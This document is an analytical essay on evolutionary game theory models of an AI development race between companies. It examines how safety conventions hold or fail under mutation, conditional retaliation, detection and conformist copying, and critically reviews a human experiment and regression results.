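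Another argument also points to the risk-dominant convention. In a model by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull, players can avoid mistakes through effort, and they weigh that effort against the payoff they would lose. They then make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant convention, where a mistake loses them more. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), which describes this model, argues that the result comes from players' attention to payoff losses and not from the effort of avoiding mistakes as such.

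These accounts lead to opposite predictions about the race at 0.75. Developers earn 1 each under the safety convention and 0.375 under the unsafe one, so if dissatisfaction leads developers to experiment, unsafe developers should experiment more. But a developer that deviates alone loses 0.25 under the safety convention and 0.375 under the unsafe one, so if the potential loss discourages experiments, safe developers should experiment more. Bergin and Lipman conclude that choosing between such assumptions requires a model of what mutations are and why they happen. For AI developers, that would mean a model of how companies decide to abandon a safety practice.

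Such decisions are also unlikely to be independent. The race model draws each mutation separately, as does the example in Bergin and Lipman. But companies that cut corners usually do so on purpose, and a common cause, such as a rival's surprise release, a fall in funding or the repeal of a law, can lead many of them to do so in the same month. Some might agree to defect together. This correlation has a large effect on a safety convention, as the figures for 100 developers at a setback probability of 0.75 and β = 0.1 show.

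| Developers who turn unsafe together | Chance that everyone ends up unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1 in 22 million |
| 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 26 |
| 40 | 1 in 2 |

If a shock turned 30 of the 100 developers unsafe once every ten years, and the industry recovered in between, the safety convention would last about 260 years on average instead of two billion. If each shock turned 40 developers unsafe, it would last about 20 years. Under strong selection, how long the convention lasts depends far more on the frequency and size of such shocks than on how often single developers experiment.

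## Conditional safety in long races

Most of the developers considered so far either always take precautions or never do. A developer can also respond to what its rival does. The Conditionally Safe (CS) strategy, which starts SAFE and then copies the rival's last move, is the race version of tit-for-tat. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* starts from the three equivalent strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect.

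There is some evidence that people respond this way. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants' odds of playing UNSAFE were roughly twice as high if their rival had just done so.

### Why retaliation needs a long race

When an AU developer meets a CS developer, the AU developer moves 1.5 steps in the first round and the CS developer moves one. From then on both are unsafe and equally fast, so the CS developer stays half a step behind until the end.

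In the short race, a developer who falls half a step behind loses the prize, so retaliation by CS hardly changes either side's payoff. With W = 100 and a setback probability of 0.6, AU earns 60.80 per round against CS and 60.96 against AS. Against AU, CS earns 1.98 per round and AS earns 0.6, whereas two safe developers would earn 51 each. In a large population, the full payoffs make AS risk-dominant over AU above a setback probability of 0.775, and CS above 0.769. If only the prize counts, both thresholds are 0.778.

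In the long race, the prize hardly matters. Han and colleagues use a million steps, which an AU developer completes in about 667,000 rounds. It outpaces a CS rival in just one of them. Without detection, the average payoffs per round in their preprint are then very close to these:

| Long race | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Developer is AU | 2.4(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) |
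| Developer is CS | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An always-unsafe (AU) developer earns 2.4 per round throughout the race against an always-safe (AS) rival, but only 2 against a conditionally safe (CS) rival. A lone AU developer therefore earns less than its rivals when the probability of a setback exceeds 0.583 if they are all AS, or 0.50 if they are all CS.

The race length needed for this to work depends on the prize. With B = 10,000, a CS convention resists a lone AU developer if the setback probability is above 0.664 in a race of 100 steps, 0.647 at 1,000 steps, 0.571 at 10,000 and 0.512 at 100,000.

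### The long-race thresholds

Universal safety pays each developer 1 and universal corner-cutting pays 2(1 − p_r), so developers are better off if all are safe when p_r is above 0.50. For risk dominance, we add up each strategy's payoffs against itself and against the other. AS is risk-dominant over AU if

1 + 0.6 > (1 − p_r)(2.4 + 2), or p_r > 0.636.

For CS the condition is

1 + 2 > (1 − p_r)(2 + 2), or p_r > 0.25.

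This is a big difference for a strategy that behaves exactly like AS as long as everyone is safe. Han and colleagues attribute it to the threat that others may also start behaving unsafely. But that threat is fairly weak in this game, because two unsafe developers earn more per round than two safe ones before setbacks. Fernández Domingos and Han identify this ordering as a "Deadlock" game. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, retaliation leaves a defector worse off than mutual cooperation would. Here, retaliation only cuts the AU developer's earnings from 2.4 to 2, which on its own would lower the threshold from 0.636 to 0.60. The rest of the fall, from 0.60 to 0.25, occurs because the CS developer earns 2 per round instead of 0.6 once it has turned unsafe itself.

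In a race with N teams, a CS team turns unsafe as soon as any rival has. Without detection, the general conditions in their supplementary material reduce to a threshold of N·c/b for universal safety to be collectively better and c/b for CS to be risk-dominant. With three teams, universal safety is collectively better only above 0.75, but CS is risk-dominant above 0.25. The collective threshold rises with N because each team pays the full cost of its precautions out of a smaller share of the market. With four teams, each share is worth 1, the same as the cost of precautions, so universal safety is never better for the developers.

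### Detection and the zone with too much safety

Detection has a large effect in long races because an unsafe developer that is caught loses that round's market to a safe rival. Each unsafe developer is caught with probability p_fo in each round. If both developers are unsafe and only one is caught, the other gets the market, so the market is lost only when both are caught. Two unsafe developers therefore earn 2(1 − p_fo²) each before setbacks.

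The table shows how the three thresholds move, using the preprint's formulas.

| Detection probability (p_fo) | Developers are better off if all are safe above p_r = | CS is risk-dominant over AU above p_r = | AS is risk-dominant over AU above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.556 |
| 0.25 | 0.467 | 0.233 | 0.401 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 | any value |

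AS gains far more from detection than CS does. At a detection probability (p_fo) of 0.5, an AS developer earns 1.8 per round against an unsafe rival, more than the 1 it earns against a safe one, because it collects the whole market whenever the rival is caught. A CS developer earns only 1.5, because it turns unsafe and can then be caught as well. AS has the lower threshold once p_fo exceeds about 0.38. Han and colleagues also consider a harsher penalty, in which a caught developer loses its market in all later rounds too. In a long race, this has the same effect as certain detection.

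In every row of the table, the CS threshold is half the collective one. Between the two thresholds, copying favours SAFE over UNSAFE even though the developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues also call this a dilemma zone, but it is the reverse of the one in the short race. In the long-race zone, they recommend promoting risk-taking, partly by monitoring less. In the abstract of their 2020 journal version, they still conclude that some long-race conditions call for promoting risk-taking to improve social welfare.

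Welfare here again means the developers' average payoff. Without detection, universal corner-cutting earns developers an average of 1.2 each instead of 1, even though each has a 40 per cent chance of a setback and losing everything. If these setbacks did even modest harm to anyone outside the industry, the gain of 0.2 could easily disappear.

The first row is also odd because its detection probability of zero means that customers never find out about unsafe development, yet a CS developer still learns of it after one round. Even a delay of a thousand rounds would matter little, because that is only 0.15 per cent of the race. If CS developers noticed only halfway through, an AU developer would average 2.2(1 − p_r) against them, and the convention would resist it above a setback probability of 0.545 instead of 0.50. If they never noticed, CS would be the same as AS.

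### The missing setback risk

The 0.25 threshold depends on a questionable entry in the payoff matrix. A CS developer facing an AU rival is unsafe in every round but the first. The preprint describes the chance of a setback as proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so this developer's chance should be almost p_r. But the matrix lists its payoff as 2 per round, with no reduction for this risk, while the AU rival, which behaves the same way after the first round, gets 2(1 − p_r).

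If we charge the CS developer for its risk, it also earns 2(1 − p_r), and the condition for risk dominance becomes

1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), or p_r > 0.50.

The threshold doubles, which makes it equal to the threshold above which developers are collectively better off being safe. By the same algebra, the two thresholds are equal at every level of detection and, without detection, for any number of teams. CS therefore no longer produces a zone with too much safety. Such a zone remains only where p_fo is above about 0.18, and it exists there because AS developers profit from the markets of rivals who are caught.

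The supplementary material contains nearly the same correction, although Han and colleagues introduce it for another reason. They let an unsafe developer's setback destroy its rival's payoff too. In the extreme case, this multiplies the CS developer's payoff against AU by 1 − p_r, exactly as making it bear its own risk would. They report that the long-race dilemma zone shrinks and disappears, and they conclude that shared risk reduces the need for regulation. But the dilemma would also disappear without shared risk if CS developers bore their own risk.

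The original entry can be defended if only the winner of a race, or developers who tie for first place, can suffer a setback. The CS developer would then be exempt because it always finishes half a step behind AU. Fernández Domingos and Han state this rule in their 2026 experiment, and *Humans Are More Diverse* repeats it. Under the rule, a company that finishes behind keeps its round earnings however unsafe it has been.

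The exemption can matter even when the prize dominates. In the 2026 game, with a maximum setback risk of 0.90, a developer facing an AU opponent expects to earn 6.8 over the whole race if it plays AU, 5.4 if it plays AS and 16.6 if it plays CS. The CS developer's payoff is high because it earns 2 in nearly every round and is sure to keep those earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that once the risk is high enough, deliberately staying behind is safer than winning.

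The rule makes sense if the danger comes from deploying the winning system, but much less sense for accidents, leaks or lawsuits during development, which could harm a company in second place just as much. For a race that lasts hundreds of thousands of rounds and has an insignificant prize, a threshold of 0.50 seems more reasonable.

### Can safe and unsafe developers coexist?

With the preprint's payoffs, CS is risk-dominant over AU from 0.25 but resists a lone AU developer only from 0.50. In the short race, these conditions came in the opposite order. The order differs here because each strategy does better when it is rare between 0.25 and 0.50, so there aren't two stable conventions.

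At a setback probability of 0.40, an AU developer earns 1.2 against either strategy. A CS developer earns 1 against another CS developer but 2 against AU. If a share x of a large population is AU, the average CS developer earns

(1 − x) + 2x = 1 + x.

This equals 1.2 when x is 0.20. Below that share AU developers earn more and spread, and above it CS developers earn more, so the population should settle at 20 per cent AU. In total, about 36 per cent of development is unsafe, because CS developers also turn unsafe in the fifth of their races that are against AU.

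Such a mixture can last a very long time in a large population, as Antal and Scheuring show, but at the published values, β = 0.1 and Z = 100, it would not persist. The pull towards the resting point is too weak. With 10 per cent of developers unsafe, AU leads by only about 0.1, so a CS developer that compares itself with an AU developer switches with probability 0.5025. Starting from 20 AU developers and without mutation, one strategy disappears after about 11,000 steps of the copying process on average, or 110 per developer. With no selection at all, it would take about 9,900. The strategy that disappears is AU in about 95 per cent of cases. For coexistence to last, selection would have to be much stronger or the population much larger, since the barrier to losing the unsafe minority grows roughly as exp(0.02βZ). That factor is 1.2 at the published values but about 20,000 if βZ is 500.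 (The rapid loss of one strategy also makes the rare-mutation approximation less of a problem here than it would be under strong selection.)

If only the conditionally safe (CS) and always unsafe (AU) strategies are available and mutations are rare, the whole population is CS about 95 per cent of the time, even though everyone would earn more if all were unsafe. If the model deducts CS developers' setback risk from their payoffs, AU earns more than CS in every mixture, so the two no longer coexist and the long-run share of CS falls to about 26 per cent.

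### How a convention loses its defences

Above 0.50, a population of CS developers resists AU. But as long as everyone is safe, AS and CS earn the same, so AS can spread by chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes this process, known as neutral invasion, for tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators drift into the population, and once they are common enough, defectors can exploit them and take over.

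Take a setback probability of 0.55. An AU developer earns 1.08 against AS and 0.90 against CS, while safe developers earn 1 among themselves. If a share y of the safe developers is AS, a lone AU developer earns

1.08y + 0.90(1 − y) = 0.90 + 0.18y,

which exceeds 1 when y is above about 0.56. In a population of 100, a new AS strategy has a 1 in 56 chance of drifting that far, and an outside observer would notice no change in how anyone develops AI. What the industry has lost is its readiness to respond.

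Conditional cooperators can also replace defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes a full cycle in a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected under neutral drift. Unconditional cooperators then replace tit-for-tat, and defectors return.

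How much this cycle matters in the race depends on whether CS developers bear their own risk. The table shows the long-run share of AU at a setback probability of 0.55, with 100 developers, a million steps, rare mutations and β = 1, the strongest selection Han and colleagues try in the long race.

| Payoffs | Only CS and AU available | AS available as well |
|---|---|---|
| As in the preprint | practically 0% | about 1% |
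| CS bears its own setback risk | about 1% | about 27% |

With the preprint's payoffs, a lone CS developer in an unsafe industry earns about twice as much as its rivals, so the industry becomes safe again almost immediately. If the CS developer bears its own risk, it earns almost the same as its rivals and gains an advantage only once there are other CS developers to race against. Its chance of taking over is about 2 per cent, so the unsafe convention lasts much longer each time the cycle reaches it. At β = 0.1, selection is so weak that AU accounts for 39 per cent of the long run even without AS, and adding AS raises this only to 43 per cent.

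These figures assume that every mutation is equally likely. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) shows that other reasonable assumptions lead to less cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same could well be true of safety in the race, because a company can stop monitoring its rivals more easily than it can start. If CS developers switched to AS five times as often as any other mutation occurred, AU's share would rise from 27 to about 58 per cent.

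In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mistakes help unconditional cooperators, because one accidental defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other for many rounds. In the race, two CS developers would also start to alternate after a slip, with one unsafe in each round. But each would average 1.5 per round before setbacks while being unsafe only half the time, for an expected payoff of 1.5(1 − p_r/2). At a setback probability p_r of 0.55, this is 1.09, more than the 1 they earn by staying safe.

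Below a setback probability of two thirds, occasional mistakes therefore favour CS over AS and counteract the drift. But with these mistakes, the convention is no longer very safe. In a race of a million steps, even one mistake in every 10,000 rounds makes a pair of CS developers play UNSAFE about half the time.

Adding more strategies would not necessarily solve the problem of drift. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that no strategy can withstand every indirect invasion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves when any strategy is allowed. In an indirect invasion, a harmless new strategy makes it possible for a harmful one to invade.

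## Developers who open with an unsafe move

In a long race, a developer that opens SAFE and then copies its rival can protect a safety convention. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy called Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which also copies the rival's last move but opens UNSAFE. They use a model with CAS, AS, AU and CS to interpret an experiment in which pairs of people played the race for money.

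Their race lasts at least five rounds. It ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and each later one, so it averages nine rounds. The developer that has moved furthest wins a prize of 100, or half of that in a tie. As before, payoffs are totals for the whole race, losers cannot suffer a setback, and a winner's risk of one grows in proportion to its share of unsafe rounds, up to p_r.

### Two stable conventions with AS and AU

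With only the two unconditional strategies, the expected payoffs follow from the average length of nine rounds.

| Whole-race payoff | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Developer is AU | (1 − p_r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p_r) |

A lone AU developer earns less than its safe rivals when p_r is above 0.515, because its payoff of 121.6(1 − p_r) is then below their 59. A lone AS developer earns less than its unsafe rivals when p_r is below 0.921, because its payoff of 5.4 is then below their 68(1 − p_r). Both conventions are therefore stable when p_r is between 0.515 and 0.921. In the original short race, SAFE became stable only at 0.665. The threshold is lower here because an unsafe developer no longer gains from finishing sooner.

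At a maximum risk of 0.6, AU earns 48.64 against AS and 27.2 against AU. If a share x of a large population is unsafe, AS does better when

59 − 53.6x > 48.64 − 21.44x,

so the invasion barrier is 10.36/32.16, or about 32 per cent. At 0.9 it is 97 per cent. Judged by AU alone, a safety convention looks fairly robust at the first risk level and almost impossible to overturn at the second.

### How one unsafe move defeats Always Safe

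Against an AS rival, a CAS developer makes an unsafe move of 1.5 steps in the first round and then copies the rival's safe moves. It finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Because it is unsafe in only one of the W rounds, its chance of a setback is p_r/W. This chance averages 0.132p_r over the possible race lengths, and the developer's expected payoff is about 110.4 − 14.4p_r.

| Maximum risk | AS against AS | AU against AS | CAS against AS | Average chance that CAS suffers a setback |
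|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 109.0 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 101.8 | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 97.4 | 11.9% |

(Fernández Domingos and Han estimate the payoffs of conditional strategies from 10,000 simulated races per pairing. The figures here come from summing over race lengths instead.)

AS is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At a risk of 0.9, the AS convention could withstand 97 per cent AU developers, but it has no barrier against CAS because the first CAS developer earns 65 per cent more than everyone else.

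This depends on the rule that half a step always decides the race, but less than one might expect. If a half-step lead won the prize only some of the time, and the AS rival won it otherwise, CAS at 0.9 would still out-earn the safe developers around it as long as its lead won more than about 56 per cent of races.

The takeover would also be hard to notice early on. CAS developers act unsafely once per race against AS developers but in every round against one another. About 2 per cent of all development is unsafe when CAS developers make up a tenth of the population, rising to 28 per cent when they make up half and 100 per cent when everyone uses CAS.

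### When conditional safety holds

CS does better than AS because it responds to the other developer's moves. When CS meets CAS, each copies the other's previous move, so they take turns being unsafe. They tie if the number of rounds is even, and CAS wins by half a step if it is odd. The table gives all the payoffs at the two higher risk levels, 0.6 and 0.9, in that order.

| Payoff at 0.6 / at 0.9 | Rival is AS | Rival is CS | Rival is AU | Rival is CAS |
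|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | 59 / 59 | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Developer is CS | 59 / 59 | 59 / 59 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Developer is AU | 48.6 / 12.2 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| Developer is CAS | 101.8 / 97.4 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

At 0.6, a lone CAS developer among CS developers earns 61.6, while the CS developers earn 59, so conditional safety also fails, though by a small margin. The only symmetric equilibria are AU and CAS, which behave identically when they meet each other. The same holds at 0.1.

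At a risk of 0.9, each developer in an all-AU population expects a payoff of only 6.8. A CS developer that enters this population earns 16.6, because it stays half a step behind AU and never faces the risk. CS also now resists invasion by CAS, earning 59 to CAS's 46.6, and becomes the only symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies.

This result depends on the rule that a loser cannot suffer a setback. If the CS developer bore its own risk against AU, its expected payoff would be about 3.3 instead of 16.6. Because 3.3 is less than 6.8, everyone playing AU would remain an equilibrium at 0.9, alongside conditional safety.

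Even with the rule, CS is an equilibrium but not an ESS, because AS can still spread among CS developers by drift. This drift let AU invade in the long race, and here it lets CAS invade. At 0.9, a lone CAS developer earns more than the others once about 24 per cent of them have drifted to AS.

Drift can undo an unsafe convention in the same way. An AU population resists a lone CS developer up to a maximum risk of 0.756, but a CAS population resists one only up to about 0.61, because CS can tie with CAS but never with AU. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the AU and CAS equilibria as either both stable or both unstable. That is right at the three risk levels they study but not between about 0.61 and 0.756, where AU developers can drift to CAS and then lose to CS. This probably helps explain why, in their simulations with strong selection, CS becomes the most common strategy once the maximum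 risk reaches about 0.6. CAS is the most common between about 0.2 and 0.6, and AU is the most common at lower risks.

### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to test whether the level of risk changes how safely people play. Some failed a comprehension test and more ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each played a company in one race against one other person, and after every round saw both players' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The prize of 100 was worth £2.

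They varied only the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants played UNSAFE often in all three groups:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Mean share of UNSAFE moves from round 2 on | Model's prediction at its reference setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 1.9% |

The last column comes from *Humans Are More Diverse*. The model predicts only one big change, between 60 and 90 per cent, but people did not change at all over that range.

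The researchers registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and both failed. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The other was that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they played UNSAFE. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalyses the same data and reports a correlation of −0.015 between risk appetite and UNSAFE play.

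Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group only after seeing the first results. Many participants had opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival, and a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. This group did play UNSAFE significantly more often than either of the others. But the researchers collected its data later, from November 2024 to July 2025, and about 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant once the regressions control for nationality and other characteristics, so the evidence for any effect of risk is quite weak.

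### What predicted an unsafe move

After the researchers found nothing in the planned comparisons, they looked at what had happened earlier in each race. Their regressions use 2,888 decisions from the second round on to estimate how several factors shift the log-odds that a participant plays UNSAFE. Positive coefficients mean more unsafe play. The last column shows results from the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play.

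| Predictor | No interactions, first move included | Interactions, first move left out | Interactions, first move included | Separate baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival just played UNSAFE | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
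| Participant just played UNSAFE | 0.007 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Participant opened UNSAFE | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | not included | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |

The response to the rival is the most consistent finding. In the third column, which includes interactions, the coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for participants who had just played SAFE themselves. For those who had just played UNSAFE, the factor is about 2.7. In the last column, the estimate drops by half and narrowly misses significance, so some of the apparent response may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe throughout.

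The evidence on race position is much shakier, although the paper's title is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. The coefficient changes sign between models and passes the 5 per cent threshold in only one of them, at p = 0.048. Even there it applies only after both players have just played SAFE. Adding up the interaction terms gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation:

| Last round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log-odds of UNSAFE |
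|---|---|
| Both SAFE | −0.296 |
| Participant SAFE, rival UNSAFE | −0.078 |
| Participant UNSAFE, rival SAFE | +0.170 |
| Both UNSAFE | +0.205 |

The point estimates suggest that after making an unsafe move themselves, participants if anything played unsafe more often when they were ahead. Fear of falling behind may well be real, but these regressions don't establish it as a general pattern.

*Humans Are More Diverse* refits the main regression and recovers nearly identical coefficients, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new evidence about people. It also trains a classifier to predict each move from the previous moves, the gap, the risk level and the round number. The rival's last move is by far the most useful predictor. Yet the classifier's balanced accuracy is only 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

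*Humans Are More Diverse* offers modest support for including CAS. It sorts participants into four types, with about half in a group that opens aggressively and tends to reciprocate, and 39 per cent in one that opens cautiously. These shares are rough because the groups overlap a good deal.

In the same study, language models also played the race, and their play differed far more between models than people's play did between risk levels. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theoretical switch, playing UNSAFE almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. It is unclear how far such play reflects an understanding of the game. In a separate audit, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but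 updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

### Strong selection or mostly noise

Fernández Domingos and Han compare the human results with their four-strategy model at two settings. The reference setting has selection intensity β = 2 and mutation rate μ = 0.02. For the second setting, they fix μ at 0.05 and find that β = 0.01 fits the data best. They report that this noisier version reproduces the small difference between the two higher risk levels and their larger difference from the lowest.

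The two settings describe very different populations. In a safe population at a maximum risk of 0.6, a lone AU developer earns 48.6 and everyone else earns 59. A safe developer that compares itself with the AU developer copies it about once in a billion times at β = 2, but 47 per cent of the time at β = 0.01. With μ = 0.05, one update in 20 is also random, so a population of 100 hardly ever settles on a single strategy, and fixation probabilities and the rare-mutation shortcut are of little use.

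A stable convention can disappear under these conditions. With only AS and AU, SAFE is an ESS at 0.6 and has a barrier of 32 per cent at either setting, since the barrier depends only on payoffs. In a large population that follows the copying and experimentation rule from the discussion of mutation rates, the reference setting keeps an initially safe population at about 1 per cent unsafe. At the fitted setting, random experiments push the unsafe share past the barrier, and the population ends up about three quarters unsafe wherever it starts. At 0.9, the fitted setting leaves only about 11 per cent unsafe. If AI developers were as noisy as the fit suggests, only conventions with a large margin in payoffs would last, and the ESS test would be a poor guide to which ones do.

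But the fit is poor evidence that they are. The researchers chose the mutation rate themselves, and a low β can make up for anything the model leaves out, such as stable differences between people or gradual responses to the size of a lead. Noise also does not always help explain human behaviour. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, which simulates how people divide a sum of money, raising the mutation rate to 0.1 made the results match experimental data less well.

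Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, caution against comparing average behaviour in an experiment with a simulation without also comparing how strategies change over time. They note that people update their strategies quite differently from the agents in these models. Their caution is relevant here because two very different processes could easily produce the same three averages.

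The four strategies also can't show whether developers fear falling behind or simply copy their rivals, the two explanations suggested by the regressions. Fernández Domingos and Han describe both conditional strategies as stand-ins for a richer rule that depends on race position, with CAS placing more weight on catching up, but CAS ignores position by definition. A developer that played UNSAFE only when behind would make the same moves as CS against all four strategies, so the model would give the same results under either explanation.

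Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of the study's limits:

- The race is short and highly simplified, and their model has only a few fixed strategies.
- Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas real safety failures can harm rivals and the public.
- The main findings are exploratory, and the regressions do not show that one player's move caused the other's.
- Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much less unsafe people would have been without competition.

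Participants met one rival in one race and never saw how other pairs were doing, so a successful strategy could not spread through a population by being copied. This is the biggest gap for judging whether a safety convention is stable. β and μ are supposed to describe how strategies spread this way, but here they come from moves within separate two-person races.

Experiments with larger groups can show copying more directly. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, participants in a cooperation game could compare themselves with several others. The more the best user of another strategy out-earned them, the more likely they were to switch to it, as the copying rule assumes. They also switched spontaneously when everyone around them was using the same strategy as they were, and these switches became less frequent over time but never rare. A similar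 experiment with a race game, in which a few players are instructed to open with UNSAFE, could test whether those players switch to safe play or the safe majority starts to copy them.

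## Copying what pays and copying what is common

Under the copying rule in the race papers, unsafe developers need higher earnings or luck to win over a safe majority. But a company may also copy a strategy because it is common, regardless of what it earns, which researchers call conformist imitation. It may then keep its precautions simply because nearly every other company takes them. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, point out that newcomers especially often cannot see what others earn. Copying the majority can then be a good substitute for copying the successful.

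No published AI race model seems to include conformist copying, so the race results below come from adding conformity to the published payoffs.

### Two ways to combine the rules

A modeller can let each developer switch between the two rules. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009), a player who reconsiders its strategy picks a random neighbour. With probability 1 − α, the player may copy the neighbour if the neighbour had a higher payoff. With probability α, it may instead copy the neighbour if the neighbour's strategy is more common nearby than the player's own. The larger the difference in payoff or frequency, the more likely the player is to copy.

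If everyone can meet everyone, the share of safe developers grows under these rules when

(1 − α)(f_S − f_U)/θ + α(1 − 2x) > 0,

where x is the unsafe share, f_S and f_U are the average payoffs, and θ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. When the short race is a prisoner's dilemma, θ is 2q in the simplified units, and a lone defector fails to spread if α exceeds (2q − 1)/(4q − 1). At a setback probability of 0.6, one conformist update in seven is enough. That share depends on how strongly each rule responds to differences, however. If developers used the race papers' payoff rule at β = 0.1 and otherwise always sided with the majority, about 32 per cent of updates would have to be conformist.

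The alternative is a single rule with a bonus for common strategies. Molleman and colleagues represent conformity as a coordination game, in which a strategy's payoff rises with the number of people using it, and blend its payoffs with those of the real game. The software package *DyPy* (Nande, Ferdowsian and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general version. In these blends, giving more weight to popularity means giving less to payoffs from the real game, so conformity also weakens selection.

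To keep those effects apart in the race, we can leave the payoffs alone and add a term to the exponent of the copying rule. An unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one then switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−[β(f_S − f_U) + κ(1 − 2x)])).

Here 1 − 2x is the SAFE share minus the UNSAFE share, and κ is the strength of conformity. The probability that a safe developer copies an unsafe role model is one minus the probability that an unsafe developer copies a safe one. If both developers earn the same and almost the whole industry is safe, the unsafe developer switches with probability 0.50 when κ is zero, 0.55 when κ is 0.2 and 0.88 when κ is 2.

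### A barrier closer to one half

SAFE gains ground whenever the sum in square brackets is positive. In the short race, a safe developer earns u(1 − x) and an unsafe one uq(2 − x), where u is half the prize per round. With x close to zero, SAFE therefore resists a lone defector if

κ > βu(2q − 1).

In the standard example βu is 5, so κ must exceed 1 to protect the convention when the setback probability is 0.6. Payoffs alone would not protect it, because a lone defector earns 1.2 while its safe rivals earn 1. With κ = 2, a safe developer that compares itself with the defector copies it only 27 per cent of the time. When the defector compares itself with a safe rival, it returns to SAFE 73 per cent of the time even though it earns more, which is a strong assumption about a company that profits from cutting corners.

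Setting the sum to zero and solving for x gives the invasion barrier:

x* = [βu(1 − 2q) + κ] / [βu(1 − q) + 2κ].

The table shows it for s = 1.5 and βu = 5.

| Setback probability (p_r) | Barrier with κ = 0 | κ = 2 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | none | 22% |
| 0.60 | none | 17% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 67% | 60% |

Where payoffs already create a barrier, conformity changes it to a weighted average of the old barrier and one half, with weights βu(1 − q) and 2κ. Conformity can therefore move the barrier towards one half but not past it. At a setback probability of 0.778, the barrier is already one half, so conformity does not move it. Alternating between rules has the same effect. With the rules in Peña and colleagues, the barrier at a setback probability of 0.6 is also 17 per cent if a quarter of updates are conformist.

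Conformity enlarges the smaller of the two basins of attraction, so it favours SAFE when the setback probability is below 0.778 and UNSAFE when it is above. At 0.90, an unsafe industry would move towards safety once 18 per cent of developers had switched if they copied on payoffs alone, but with κ = 2 it takes 33 per cent. Strong conformity can also hold developers in a convention that leaves them all worse off. At a setback probability of 0.1, well inside the innovation zone, everyone would earn more if all were unsafe, but a κ above 8.5 would stop a lone developer from spreading UNSAFE.

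A convention needs less conformity (κ) when selection intensity (β) is lower. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the κ required at 0.6 from 1 to 0.1. When developers respond only weakly to one another's earnings, even a slight tendency to follow the crowd can decide the outcome.

### Both conventions last longer

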